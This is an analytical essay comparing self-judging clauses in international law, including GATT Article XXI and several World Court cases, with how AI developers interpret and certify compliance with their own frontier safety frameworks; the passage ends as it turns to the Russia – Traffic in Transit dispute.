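# Self-judging clauses in international law as a model for AI developers judging their own compliance

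## What a self-judging clause is and how AI safety commitments resemble one

A self-judging clause is a treaty provision that lets a state decide whether an exception to its obligations applies. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade agreement that is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Most of the GATT restricts what governments may do to imports and exports, but Article XXI allows a state to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Since 2008, international courts and trade panels have held that a state must still use such a power in good faith. Companies that develop advanced AI hold a similar power when they write safety commitments, interpret them and announce that they have kept them. Whether a good-faith rule would work for those companies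 is a newer question, and no court has yet applied the treaty cases to them.

### The wording of Article XXI

The words "which it considers", near the start of paragraph (b), let the state judge for itself. The paragraph then lists three kinds of action: those relating to nuclear materials, those relating to the traffic in arms and other supplies for a military establishment, and those taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The word "considers" is not repeated in the list. The natural reading is that a state judges whether its measure is necessary, while the existence of a war or an emergency is an objective condition, which an outside judge decides afresh. A WTO panel adopted that reading in 2019.

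Lawyers disagree about whether "which it considers" governs only the word "necessary" or also "essential security interests", and Ikeda (2023) sets out both positions. On the wider reading, a government could declare its furniture industry an essential security interest and a panel could not overrule it, whereas on the narrower reading the panel could judge for itself whether furniture has anything to do with security. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, a study of self-judging clauses across international law, thought a tribunal could adopt the narrower reading.

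The neighbouring paragraphs assign this judgment differently. Paragraph (a) allows a state to withhold information if it "considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and does not limit this to listed situations. Paragraph (c), which covers action under the United Nations Charter, does not use the word "considers".

The negotiators added "considers" to Article XXI late in the drafting. A blog post, *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), reproduces an earlier draft from the New York round of the talks, which excepted measures taken in wartime or another emergency and "relating to the protection of the essential security interests of a Member". That draft also made the security exception subject to a proviso against arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The adopted article includes "considers" and omits the proviso. An American document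 of September 1947, quoted in *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018), explains that the new wording lets members apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine", and it names the Senate Finance Committee beside the change. The document is decent evidence of what the American side wanted, but weaker evidence of what the other delegations thought they were accepting. It also leaves open whether anyone may check a member's determination afterwards.

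### Why states want such clauses, and the objection to them

A government that signs a trade treaty binds its successors for decades, in circumstances it cannot foresee. Schill and Briese describe the self-judging clause as a safety valve for this problem. The state accepts real obligations but keeps control over the few matters it will not let a foreign judge decide, above all security. Without such a clause, they suggest, some states might prefer not to cooperate at all. On this view, the clause increases cooperation more than it reduces it, provided that states use it only for the purposes they intended when they agreed to it.

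The objection to self-judging clauses is that an obligation a party can cancel at will does not bind that party. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht of the International Court of Justice made this objection in the 1950s, when he considered a declaration in which a state accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over matters that the state itself determined to be domestic. He wrote that a text that lets a party determine whether its own obligation exists is not a legal instrument but "a declaration of a political principle and purpose" (quoted in Schill, *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*).

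Schill and Briese argue that enforcing a self-judging clause in a treaty as written is not contradictory, because the other parties read the clause and consented to it. They concede that this argument does not extend to one-sided declarations like the one Lauterpacht considered, because no other party agreed to them. They also argue that the discretion has limits a court can enforce. If so, the obligation keeps some force even when the party bound by it makes the first judgment, and most of the case law concerns how much.

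### Implicit and explicit clauses: Nicaragua v. United States

Before the 1980s a state could argue with some confidence that security is so plainly a matter for governments that any security exception is self-judging, even without the words "which it considers". Scholars call this implicit self-judgment. An explicit self-judging clause has words that give the decision to the state, such as "if the state considers", "if it determines" or "in its opinion".

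The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, dealt with the implicit kind in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. It had also mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked ports and oil installations, and imposed a trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua relied in part on the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. That treaty had its own security exception, also numbered Article XXI, for measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests".

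The Court noted that the 1956 treaty exempts necessary measures, not "those considered by a party to be such", whereas the GATT exempts what a state "considers necessary". The Court would therefore decide necessity itself, asking first whether the risk to the security interests was reasonable and then whether the measures were "not merely useful but 'necessary'".

The Court held that none of the American measures met the test of necessity, and that the mining and the attacks "cannot possibly be justified" on that ground. In May 1985, the President accompanied the embargo with a formal finding that Nicaragua's policies were an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security. That finding could not justify anything done before it was made. It also gave little support to the embargo itself, since Nicaragua's policies, and American criticism of them, had been the same for four years,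 and no evidence showed how those policies had become a threat that month.

The Court reviewed the merits in full because the clause lacked one short phrase. It did not say what it would have done had the phrase been there. Schill and Briese read the judgment as hinting that the Court would then have had no jurisdiction at all, but the Court declined to take that approach when a truly self-judging clause came before it in 2008.

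Treaty drafters can make a clause self-judging by adding a few words. Schill compares two American investment treaties. The 1995 treaty with Albania permits "measures necessary" for essential security interests, and the 1998 treaty with Mozambique permits a party to take measures "that it considers necessary" for them. The two clauses otherwise match almost word for word.

Investment tribunals took the same view after Argentina's financial crisis of 2001–2002. Argentina argued that the plain word "necessary" in its investment treaty with the United States was self-judging. The tribunal in CMS v. Argentina replied that when states intend to give themselves the right to decide what is necessary, they "do so expressly". The tribunal in LG&E v. Argentina added that even under a self-judging clause, the state's decision would be "subject to a good faith review anyway".

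A court may give a government leeway even without any such words. The European Convention on Human Rights allows emergency measures only as far as the situation strictly requires and does not mention what the state considers necessary, but the European Court of Human Rights regularly leaves governments wide room to decide whether an emergency exists. Schill and Briese call this deference, meaning restraint that judges choose to exercise and can withdraw in the next case. They distinguish it from discretion, which the treaty gives to the state and which a tribunal cannot override without exceeding its powers.

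### Good faith

Good faith has a fairly definite meaning in treaty law, rooted partly in the duty to carry out what one has agreed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith (Article 26) and to interpret it in good faith, in the light of its object and purpose (Article 31). A state that reads an exception so broadly that nothing remains of the rule breaks this duty, even if the words, taken alone, would allow that reading.

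The other root is a ban on using a discretion for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Domestic courts routinely apply this rule to officials. A mayor with the power to close streets for public safety may not close one to ruin a rival's shop, even if the order follows the required form. Applied to treaties, the rule means that a state given discretion to protect its security may not use it to protect its car makers.

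Good faith governs how a party performs a commitment, but it cannot by itself create an obligation. Schill and Briese cite the International Court of Justice, which held this in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras. A promise must therefore be binding before anyone can ask whether the promise-maker acted in good faith.

Two tests are often confused here, one for honest belief and one for a reasonable link between the act and its aim. Suppose a minister sincerely believes that banning imported cheese will deter an invasion. This belief is honest, but the ban has no reasonable link to its aim. Now suppose another minister bans steel imports from a hostile neighbour as a favour to a steel company in the home district. The ban might well protect the supply of armour plate, so the link is reasonable, but the minister is not acting honestly. A review that tests only for honest belief would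 allow the cheese ban and reject the steel ban, provided evidence of the motive came out. A review that tests only for the link would do the opposite.

Some commentators would limit good-faith review to whether the state's stated reasons are genuine. Schill and Briese propose a broader review, modeled on how domestic courts review officials' decisions. A tribunal would ask whether the state investigated the facts properly, understood the legal framework, followed the proper procedure and weighed considerations relevant to the treaty's purpose, but it would not remake the decision itself. Under the GATT, it would also ask whether the measure serves security or merely trade protection, and whether a clearly less restrictive measure would obviously work as well.

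A test of honesty alone may catch only careless states, because judges rarely have access to cabinet meetings. A test of the link between act and aim uses evidence that outsiders can examine, but the more strictly a tribunal applies it, the closer the tribunal comes to making the judgment that the clause reserved to the state. The burden of proof also matters. International law presumes that states act in good faith, which could mean that the complaining state must prove bad faith. Schill and Briese point out that this would remove nearly all accountability in security cases, because the government that invoked the clause holds the information that would show bad faith.

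### Safety frameworks

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a treaty commitment is its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, though twenty companies had promised one.

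The commitments are usually conditional. If a model reaches a threshold, meaning a set level of capability or risk, the developer must apply a safeguard. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. The matching safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys the model. The two main kinds of safeguard are security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on use, such as filters and monitoring. Nine of the twelve frameworks also had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

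The developer itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff run the evaluations, or choose who runs them, and its managers decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based. Under Amazon's policy, its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards" once evaluations showed that a model had crossed a threshold. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they offer more flexibility than numerical ones, and xAI described thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize".

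*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most serious steps, including pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the role of internal audit. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more in practice. They also apply to the 2025 frameworks, which developers revise often, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR listed.

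The wording that METR collected is closer to the 1956 treaty than to the GATT. It includes "sufficiently minimize" without adding "in OpenAI's opinion". In Nicaragua, the absence of such a phrase left the decision to the judges, but only because another article of the treaty sent disputes about its interpretation and application to the Court. A voluntary framework has no such article, so nobody else has the authority to decide, and the developer's judgment is final by default. No court has compared the two kinds of text, and the comparison here is only an analogy.

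The analogy is also imperfect in a way that favours the developer. A treaty obligation applies from the start, and a state that wants to escape it has to invoke the exception, usually in public and with some explanation. A developer's framework requires the stricter safeguards only once the developer finds that a model has crossed the threshold. Without that finding, no duty to apply them arises, and there may be no invocation for anyone to challenge.

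A voluntary framework may not be legally binding at all. The Nicaragua judgment also considered whether a political commitment was binding. In 1979 Nicaragua's revolutionary leadership told the Organization of American States that it planned free elections, and the United States later accused it of breaking a solemn commitment. The Court found only an "essentially political pledge" and no instrument with legal force. It added that even a binding pledge would have been made to the Organization, which alone had the power to monitor it. No court has applied either point to the Seoul commitments, but it is unclear whether the signatories meant to bind themselves in law and who could hold them to it if they did. Legislation in California and the European Union now gives some frameworks a legal basis that the Seoul text lacked.

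### Three powers

A developer may hold any of three powers over a commitment: to interpret it, to find the facts that trigger it, and to change it. These powers raise different problems, so it is too imprecise to say only that developers "judge themselves".

Applying OpenAI's biology threshold requires deciding what counts as "meaningful" assistance. Saving a novice two weeks of reading might qualify, or the model might have to get the novice past a step that would otherwise have ended the attempt. This is a question of interpretation, and a critic who has only the published text can argue about it on equal terms with OpenAI.

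Fact-finding is much harder for outsiders to contest. Tests are needed to establish whether a model offers such assistance, and the developer usually controls the model, the test conditions and the results. A half-hearted test will tend to make a model look harmless. METR found provisions on drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Under the other five, a developer could honestly report that its model had stayed below the threshold after a test that was unlikely to show otherwise. That report would pass a test of honesty but might fail a review of whether the developer had investigated the facts properly.

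The GATT has no close counterpart to a developer's power to change its own commitment. A state may judge what is necessary for its security, but it cannot rewrite Article XXI on its own. Its closest equivalent is the right to leave a treaty, which can also be self-judging. For example, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. All twelve frameworks, by contrast, provided for their own revision. There are good reasons for this, since knowledge of AI risks changes quickly and a threshold written two years ago may now measure the wrong thing. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions without clear justification. They argue that when a company publishes neither a log of changes nor its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is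 adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

Good-faith review is awkward to apply to this third power because it examines how a party used its discretion under a text, and assumes that the text does not change in the meantime. In the Nicaragua case, the United States gave notice on the day of the embargo that it was terminating the 1956 treaty. The treaty required one year's written notice, so its terms still bound the United States, and the International Court of Justice held that the embargo violated them. A developer can rewrite a voluntary framework with immediate effect, unless a law or a contract imposes a waiting period.

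## Three World Court cases on a state's right to judge for itself

### Norwegian Loans

The International Court of Justice, or World Court, can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. A state can consent in advance by filing a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute, the treaty that governs the Court. The declaration covers future legal disputes with any other state that has filed one, and a state may attach reservations to it. In 1949 France used a reservation to exclude matters that were essentially domestic "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". This wording made the reservation self-judging because it let France decide which disputes were domestic.

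France then faced its own reservation in a case it brought against Norway. Between 1885 and 1909, the Norwegian state and two Norwegian banks had sold bonds in France and elsewhere, and the French government maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold. Norway suspended the conversion of its banknotes into gold in 1914, and a law of 1923 let a debtor who had promised gold postpone payment if the creditor refused banknotes. French diplomats complained from 1925. Norway replied that this was a matter for Norwegian courts, and in 1955 France took the case to The Hague. Norway objected that contracts under Norwegian law were outside the Court's jurisdiction, and added that it would rely on the French reservation if any doubt remained on that point.

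In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction over France's claim against Norway. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except in disputes that France itself understood to be domestic. Norway's declaration had no such reservation, but consent under Article 36(2) is reciprocal, which means a state is bound only to the extent that the other state is. Norway could therefore rely on France's reservation to exclude any dispute that Norway understood to be domestic.

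In its written objections, quoted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (Lauterpacht, 1957), Norway conceded that governments had to interpret the reservation in good faith. It also accepted that a government that relied on the reservation in a case that plainly had nothing to do with domestic matters would commit an abuse of right, "which would not prevent the Court from acting".

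The Court did not take up this offer. It noted that neither party had questioned the reservation's validity, and gave effect to the reservation "as it stands". It expressly left open whether such a reservation is compatible with undertaking a legal obligation at all. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* also left validity aside, but disagreed with the majority about how to read Norway's use of the reservation.

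### Lauterpacht's argument

Lauterpacht agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction, but he thought this was because the French declaration had been void from the start. One of his grounds concerned only the Court. Article 36(6) of the Statute gives the Court the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, and the reservation handed part of that power to France. His other ground was that a promise is not a legal undertaking if the promisor alone decides how far it goes. The argument has five premises:

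1. A court can act on a text only if the text creates a legal obligation.
2. A party that alone decides whether it has an obligation, and how far the obligation extends, has not undertaken one.
3. The French reservation gave France that power over practically every dispute it might face.
4. Nobody else could check how France used the power, even for good faith.
5. The Court could not strike out the self-judging words and keep the rest of the declaration.

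If all five hold, the whole declaration is void.

Lauterpacht took the second premise from contract law. The French Civil Code voided an obligation whose condition depended purely on the debtor's will. Under this rule, a promise to pay a hundred francs "if I decide that I owe them" creates no obligation. Lauterpacht added that American courts had reached similar results.

The third premise answers the objection that domestic matters are only one class of disputes and that France remained bound in all the others. Lauterpacht replied that almost anything a state does happens on its own territory and under its own laws, so a government could call nearly any dispute domestic without looking dishonest. Tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners were familiar examples. In 1955 Argentina had used a similar argument about disputed territory in Antarctica.

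Most of the later law depends on the fourth premise. In a 1953 report on the law of treaties for the United Nations' International Law Commission, Lauterpacht wrote that the duty of good faith could save such clauses. By 1957 he had changed his mind, and argued that the duty has legal meaning only if an impartial body can find out whether a party has complied with it. The governments that wrote these reservations accepted that they should use them honestly, and said that public opinion and their own reputations would restrain them. But they kept for themselves the right to judge whether they had been honest. Norway's concession therefore had no effect, because Norway could not give the Court a power that France had withheld in its reservation.

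He also worried that, to find bad faith, a court might have to show that a government's legal view was so plainly wrong that nobody could honestly hold it. That would require a close examination of the merits, which the reservation was meant to prevent.

He relied on history for the fifth premise. The French wording largely repeated a formula that the United States Senate had attached to the American declaration in 1946. India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to add similar words. Governments that went to such trouble would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without those words, so a court that removed them would bind the governments to something they had refused.

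Lauterpacht also considered the objection that many treaties bind states even though no court can hear disputes about them. He answered that those treaties fix what each party owes, and neither party may settle their meaning in a way that binds the other. On his view, a state can therefore have a legal duty without a court to rule on it, but not if the state has the right to decide conclusively what that duty is.

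Lauterpacht also observed that a state with such a reservation keeps its freedom while gaining "the moral and political advantages associated with professed adherence" to judicial settlement. He thought it was not the Court's job to judge that practice. A company that gets public credit for a safety promise it alone interprets is in a similar position, although no court has extended his point to companies.

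The argument is strong against the French declaration, but its third and fourth premises are specific to that declaration's text. If an exception covers only a narrow subject, the rest of the treaty still binds. If a court has jurisdiction from another source and nothing in the exception removes it, the court can make the impartial finding that Lauterpacht thought necessary. He called good faith an empty standard only when no one but the state may apply it.

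### The Aerial Incident case

Bulgaria soon used the United States' own formula against it. On 27 July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner that had strayed into Bulgaria's airspace, killing all 58 people on board, including Americans. The United States sued Bulgaria in 1957. The American declaration of 1946 excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", and Bulgaria, relying on reciprocity as Norway had, determined that the dispute was domestic.

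In February 1960 the American lawyers replied, much as Norway had conceded, that the reservation did not allow a state to make an arbitrary determination in bad faith. In May the American government withdrew that argument, told the Court that even an arbitrary determination under the reservation barred jurisdiction, and asked to discontinue its own case. The Court removed the case from its list on 30 May 1960 and so never ruled on the point.

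The most likely explanation is that American officials cared more about keeping the reservation intact for future cases than about winning this one. A good-faith limit would have helped the United States against Bulgaria but hurt it whenever another state sued it. The episode has little weight as a legal precedent because no judge decided anything, but it suggests that a party that expects to need its discretion again will resist limits on it. The final position of the United States, whose Senate had devised the formula, was also Lauterpacht's fourth premise.

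### Djibouti v. France

The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), usually known as Djibouti v. France, arose from the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge on secondment to Djibouti's Ministry of Justice. His charred body was found on 19 October 1995, 80 kilometres from the city of Djibouti. An investigation in Djibouti concluded that he had killed himself. In France, his family obtained a murder investigation, and one witness implicated several Djiboutians, including Ismaël Omar Guelleh, who later became Djibouti's president. In November 2004 a judge in Djibouti asked France for its case file, which ran to 35 volumes.

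A 1986 convention obliged France and Djibouti to give each other "the widest measure of mutual assistance" in criminal cases. Article 2(c) allowed either country to refuse a request "if the requested State considers" that carrying it out is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. On 8 February 2005 Sophie Clément, the French investigating judge, refused Djibouti's request in an internal document that cited Article 2(c). France did not send Djibouti that document, and in June the French ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request".

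Djibouti accepted that the clause gave France wide discretion, but argued that France had to act reasonably and in good faith. The Court agreed that the discretion was "very considerable" but held that its exercise "is still subject to the obligation of good faith". It cited Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and two judgments of its predecessor, from 1926 and 1932. The clause was an exception to a duty to cooperate and did not affect the Court's jurisdiction, which France had accepted for this case in a 2006 letter. The Court could therefore review France's use of the clause, a kind of review that Lauterpacht had found the French declaration did not allow.

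The Court checked whether the right authority had taken the decision, whether it had done so in good faith, and whether its reasons fell within Article 2. Djibouti argued that an investigating judge alone could not decide a matter of national security. The Court answered that this was a question of French law, and that the Paris Court of Appeal had already settled it in the judge's favour.

The Court looked for France's reasons in Clément's document. She had written that the file contained notes from the French intelligence services, which the government had declassified for her use, and that handing over the file would indirectly deliver them to "a foreign political authority". She concluded that this would endanger France's fundamental interests and the security of its agents. The Court acknowledged that she had not made clear why she could not send part of the file, with some papers removed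 or blacked out. France's lawyers did not say until the case was under way that information from the notes ran through the whole file. The Court still found that her reasons fell within Article 2(c), and it later described France as having relied on them in good faith.

So France passed because the competent official had recorded a permitted kind of reason at the time of the decision. In practice, the Court's good-faith review amounted to comparing that written reason with the list of permitted reasons. The Court did not separately investigate anyone's motives or decide whether disclosure would really have harmed France. It could hardly have decided the question of harm, since it said it had "no knowledge of the contents of the file".

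### The duty to give reasons

The Court did rule unanimously against France on one point. Article 17 of the convention provided that "[r]easons shall be given for any refusal of mutual assistance", and the ambassador's letter gave none. France said it had sent an earlier letter, dated 31 May 2005, which cited Article 2(c), but it could not prove it had done so. The Court added that even this letter would not have been enough, because it only cited the clause and "[s]ome brief further explanation was called for".

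The Court said that explaining a refusal lets the refusing state "substantiate its good faith" and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. Djibouti could have asked for the file without the intelligence notes if it had known in 2005 that they were the obstacle. But Djibouti learned Clément's reasons only in July 2007, from France's written defence, and the Court held that reasons that emerge during litigation come too late to satisfy Article 17.

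So a party with discretion over a decision may still have to explain it. The Court deferred to France on the harm that disclosure might do, but decided for itself whether France had given reasons and how much detail the treaty required. An outsider can judge those last two questions without access to secret files.

The ruling gives only limited support to a general duty to explain a refusal, because the Court based the duty on Article 17 and not on good faith. Under a treaty without such an article, a one-line refusal might break no rule, though the refusing state would still need some reasons to show if the case reached a court. The breach also had few consequences for France. The Court held that France could still rely on Article 2(c), because the convention did not make the exception conditional on compliance with Article 17. The only remedy was the finding of a breach. The Court refused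 to order France to send the file, and it refused to order publication of the reasons because they were already public.

France's refusal stood because of a document from February 2005 that Djibouti had not seen. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be an internal memorandum, written before a model's release, that records why staff judged the model to be below a threshold. No court has drawn this comparison, but if one did, the memorandum's existence and date might matter as much as the developer's public statements.

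### Judge Keith's stricter reading

In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, Keith (2008) accepted the Court's decision but thought France had failed the good-faith test. He read good faith together with the ban on abuse of rights and the French doctrine of *détournement de pouvoir*, which means using a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. On this reading, a state must use a power only for its intended purpose and ignore factors unrelated to that purpose. France's lawyers had accepted that these principles might be relevant.

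Keith then reread Clément's document and found three faults. First, Clément seemed to have considered matters unrelated to French security. She wrote that she suspected the new investigation in Djibouti was an abuse of process, and she mentioned that a Djiboutian official had ignored a witness summons. Keith allowed that these passages might be only background. Second, she had made no real assessment of harm. She knew the intelligence notes and was the only person with authority to judge them, yet she described the danger only in the most general terms. She did so even though the government had declassified the notes and had arranged to protect their authors' names.

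The last fault was that Clément neither explained why holding back the 25 notes would not be enough nor suggested that Djibouti narrow its request. The notes came to about 50 pages in a file of 35 volumes, and the defence minister had said in January 2005 that he did not oppose a partial handover. The lawyer who told the Court that the notes had permeated the whole file admitted that he had not seen them.

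Keith denied that this amounted to second-guessing France about its security. He wrote that the question was whether France had respected the convention's purpose of giving the widest assistance possible. This defence is convincing on the irrelevant factors, which a reviewer can identify without knowing anything about intelligence. It is less convincing on partial disclosure, because saying that 50 pages did not justify withholding 35 volumes comes close to saying that France withheld too much. Keith's narrower complaint, however, was that Clément had not considered releasing part of the file.

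Even so, Keith would not have ordered France to hand over the file, because in Keith's view France had "yet to make a decision, in accordance with the law". Keith would also have refused the orders Djibouti sought because it had never asked for an explanation after the ambassador's letter.

### Whaling in the Antarctic

In 2014 the Court reviewed a government's discretion far more closely. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on number and other conditions the government "thinks fit". The Convention's members later agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling, which made these permits much more valuable. Japan used them for JARPA II, a research programme in the Southern Ocean that began in 2005. Australia regarded the programme as commercial whaling in disguise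 and sued in 2010.

The Court read the discretion narrowly. Japan could choose the conditions of a permit, but whether the killing was "for purposes of" research did not depend simply on Japan's opinion. The Court therefore conducted a reasonableness review. It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and it called this an objective standard. The Court declined to examine the intentions of individual officials, so Australia did not have to prove that any of them had lied.

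Much of the evidence consisted of Japan's own figures. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a season, roughly twice the target of its previous programme, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks once the programme was fully under way. It killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales over the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan blamed the shortfalls on protest ships, a fire on one of its vessels and a diplomatic decision to spare the humpbacks.

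The Court focused more on how Japan had responded to the fall in catches than on why they had fallen. Japan had kept the same research aims and catch targets, even though one aim was to study competition between whale species and it was catching almost only minkes. Japan also maintained that it could get useful results from the smaller catch. The Court reasoned that if that was true, the targets were probably larger than the science required.

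Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Japan had launched JARPA II before the Whaling Commission's scientists had completed their final review of the earlier programme. It could not produce a proper study of whether non-lethal methods would have worked instead. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales and did not address JARPA II's objectives.

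The Court accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, but held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of" research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada, dissenting, objected that the Convention leaves this assessment primarily to the government that issues the permit. The text partly supports this objection. The words "thinks fit" do not apply to "for purposes of scientific research", so the majority could treat the purpose as an objective condition, but they do apply to the number of whales, and the majority relied heavily on numbers to decide what the purpose was.

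Japan first argued that the Court could review only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith, but by the end of the hearings it had accepted a test of objective reasonableness. In its written objections of 1956, Norway had conceded a limit on its right to judge for itself, and France did so in Djibouti v. France. So none of the three cases required the Court to impose a limit on a state that rejected outside review altogether, as the United States had in 1960.

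Japan complied with the order, but in October 2015 it amended its declaration under Article 36(2) to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea. It then began a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a season. In 2019 it left the Whaling Convention. A state that loses under a strict standard may change what it has consented to, if its treaties allow it.

### Both standards on the same facts

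The Borrel file shows how much good-faith review differs from reasonableness review. No court has applied the whaling case's reasonableness standard to Clément's refusal, so what follows is a reconstruction.

France withheld all 35 volumes with the stated aim of protecting its intelligence services and their agents. The Court's good-faith review required only that this aim be of a permitted kind. Under reasonableness review, the Court would have asked what evidence connected withholding the whole file to that aim. The 50 pages, the declassification and the defence minister's letter would all have counted against France. Its only support was a lawyer's statement that the notes had permeated the whole file, and the lawyer had not seen the notes. On the evidence before the Court, France would probably have lost, but it might have won if it had proved that statement, for instance with a description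 of the file from someone who had read it.

The results differ mainly because missing evidence counted against a different party in each case. In Djibouti v. France, the Court did not know whether partial disclosure was possible, and it gave France the benefit of the doubt. In the whaling case, Japan had not shown that it had seriously studied other methods, and the Court held this against Japan.

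If the Court had reviewed JARPA II the way it reviewed Clément's document, Japan would almost certainly have won. Research is a permitted purpose, the competent authority issued the permits, and Japan's published plans gave scientific reasons for them. It would hardly have mattered that Japan planned to take humpbacks and took none.

Reasonableness review is better at catching a party that complies only in form, but it depends on evidence that outsiders can examine. Australia could use published research plans, catch figures and the testimony of independent scientists. Djibouti had no such material, because the evidence was the file it was asking for. A strict standard would have achieved little there unless France had shown the judges the file or lost the case for refusing. Disputes over AI safety tests may raise the same problem, since the developer usually holds the results.

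### What good-faith review should contain

If good faith can support both the Court's light check and Keith's much closer one, a party with discretion cannot know in advance what a court will require of it. Schill and Briese, writing a year after Djibouti v. France, tried to specify what the standard requires. They argue that a self-judging clause normally leaves a tribunal's jurisdiction intact and changes only how strictly the tribunal reviews the state's decision. Their procedural checks, such as proper fact-finding, follow how courts in Commonwealth countries, the United States, France and Germany review public officials.

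A tribunal would not weigh the state's interest against other states' interest in cooperation. The test is meant to apply whatever the subject of the clause, so a tribunal would ask the same questions about a refusal to share a criminal file as about a trade embargo.

Schill and Briese's test would probably have led to Keith's result in the Borrel case. Clément was the right official, but her document showed little sign that she had assessed the harm or considered a partial handover. Keith's view of the consequences also fits the model. He thought France still had a lawful decision to make, just as a domestic court that finds an official decided badly commonly sends the decision back instead of substituting its own. In the whaling judgment, the Court went further than Schill and Briese propose, because it judged whether the numbers made sense as well as how Japan had arrived at them.

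An official who knows the checklist can get around a procedural test by writing a memorandum that mentions every relevant factor and then doing what the minister wanted all along. Schill and Briese's approach makes this harder, because a false account of the facts may leave traces in the record, but it cannot prevent it.

*Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) takes the same position on investment treaties, which protect foreign investors against the governments of the countries where they invest. It argues that a tribunal still has jurisdiction when a treaty contains a self-judging clause, and that good faith is the proper standard. It counts 148 investment agreements since 2005 that include a self-judging security clause.

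Ma (2019) rejects the good-faith test in *International Investment and National Security Review* (*Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*), arguing that it is ambiguous and open to abuse, and that it raises problems of interpretation when a clause gives the judgment to the state. Djibouti v. France supports the charge of ambiguity, since Keith and the majority applied the same principle to the same document and disagreed about whether France had complied.

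Ma proposes replacing good-faith review with compensation. The government's decision on security would stand, but it would pay the foreign investor for the loss its measure caused. This would spare tribunals from having to call a minister dishonest or inspect secret files, and a government that used security as a cover for protectionism would at least have to pay for it. But an honest government would have to pay too, and states negotiate security exceptions largely so that they can act in an emergency without incurring liability.

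Compensation also requires a loss that a tribunal can value. An investor who has lost a factory can claim its price. Djibouti wanted documents for a murder inquiry and Australia wanted Japan to stop killing whales, so a payment would have given neither what it asked for.

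## Russia – Traffic in Transit and the plausibility test

The World Court's good-faith review in Djibouti v. France concerned one criminal file and a convention between two countries. In April 2019, a WTO panel applied good faith to Article XXI of the GATT in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a dispute that followed the breakdown of relations between Ukraine and Russia in 2014. The panel's report was the first to interpret the article, more than seventy years after governments drafted it. Russia won the case, although the panel rejected its main argument.

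### The restrictions and Ukraine's claims

Ukraine's government changed in February 2014. The new government decided not to join the Eurasian Economic Union, the customs union that Russia was setting up with Belarus and Kazakhstan. On 21 March, three days after Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine signed the political part of an association agreement with the European Union. Armed conflict followed in eastern Ukraine, and the United States, the European Union and others imposed economic sanctions on Russia. In August Russia responded by banning imports of certain foods and farm products from those countries.

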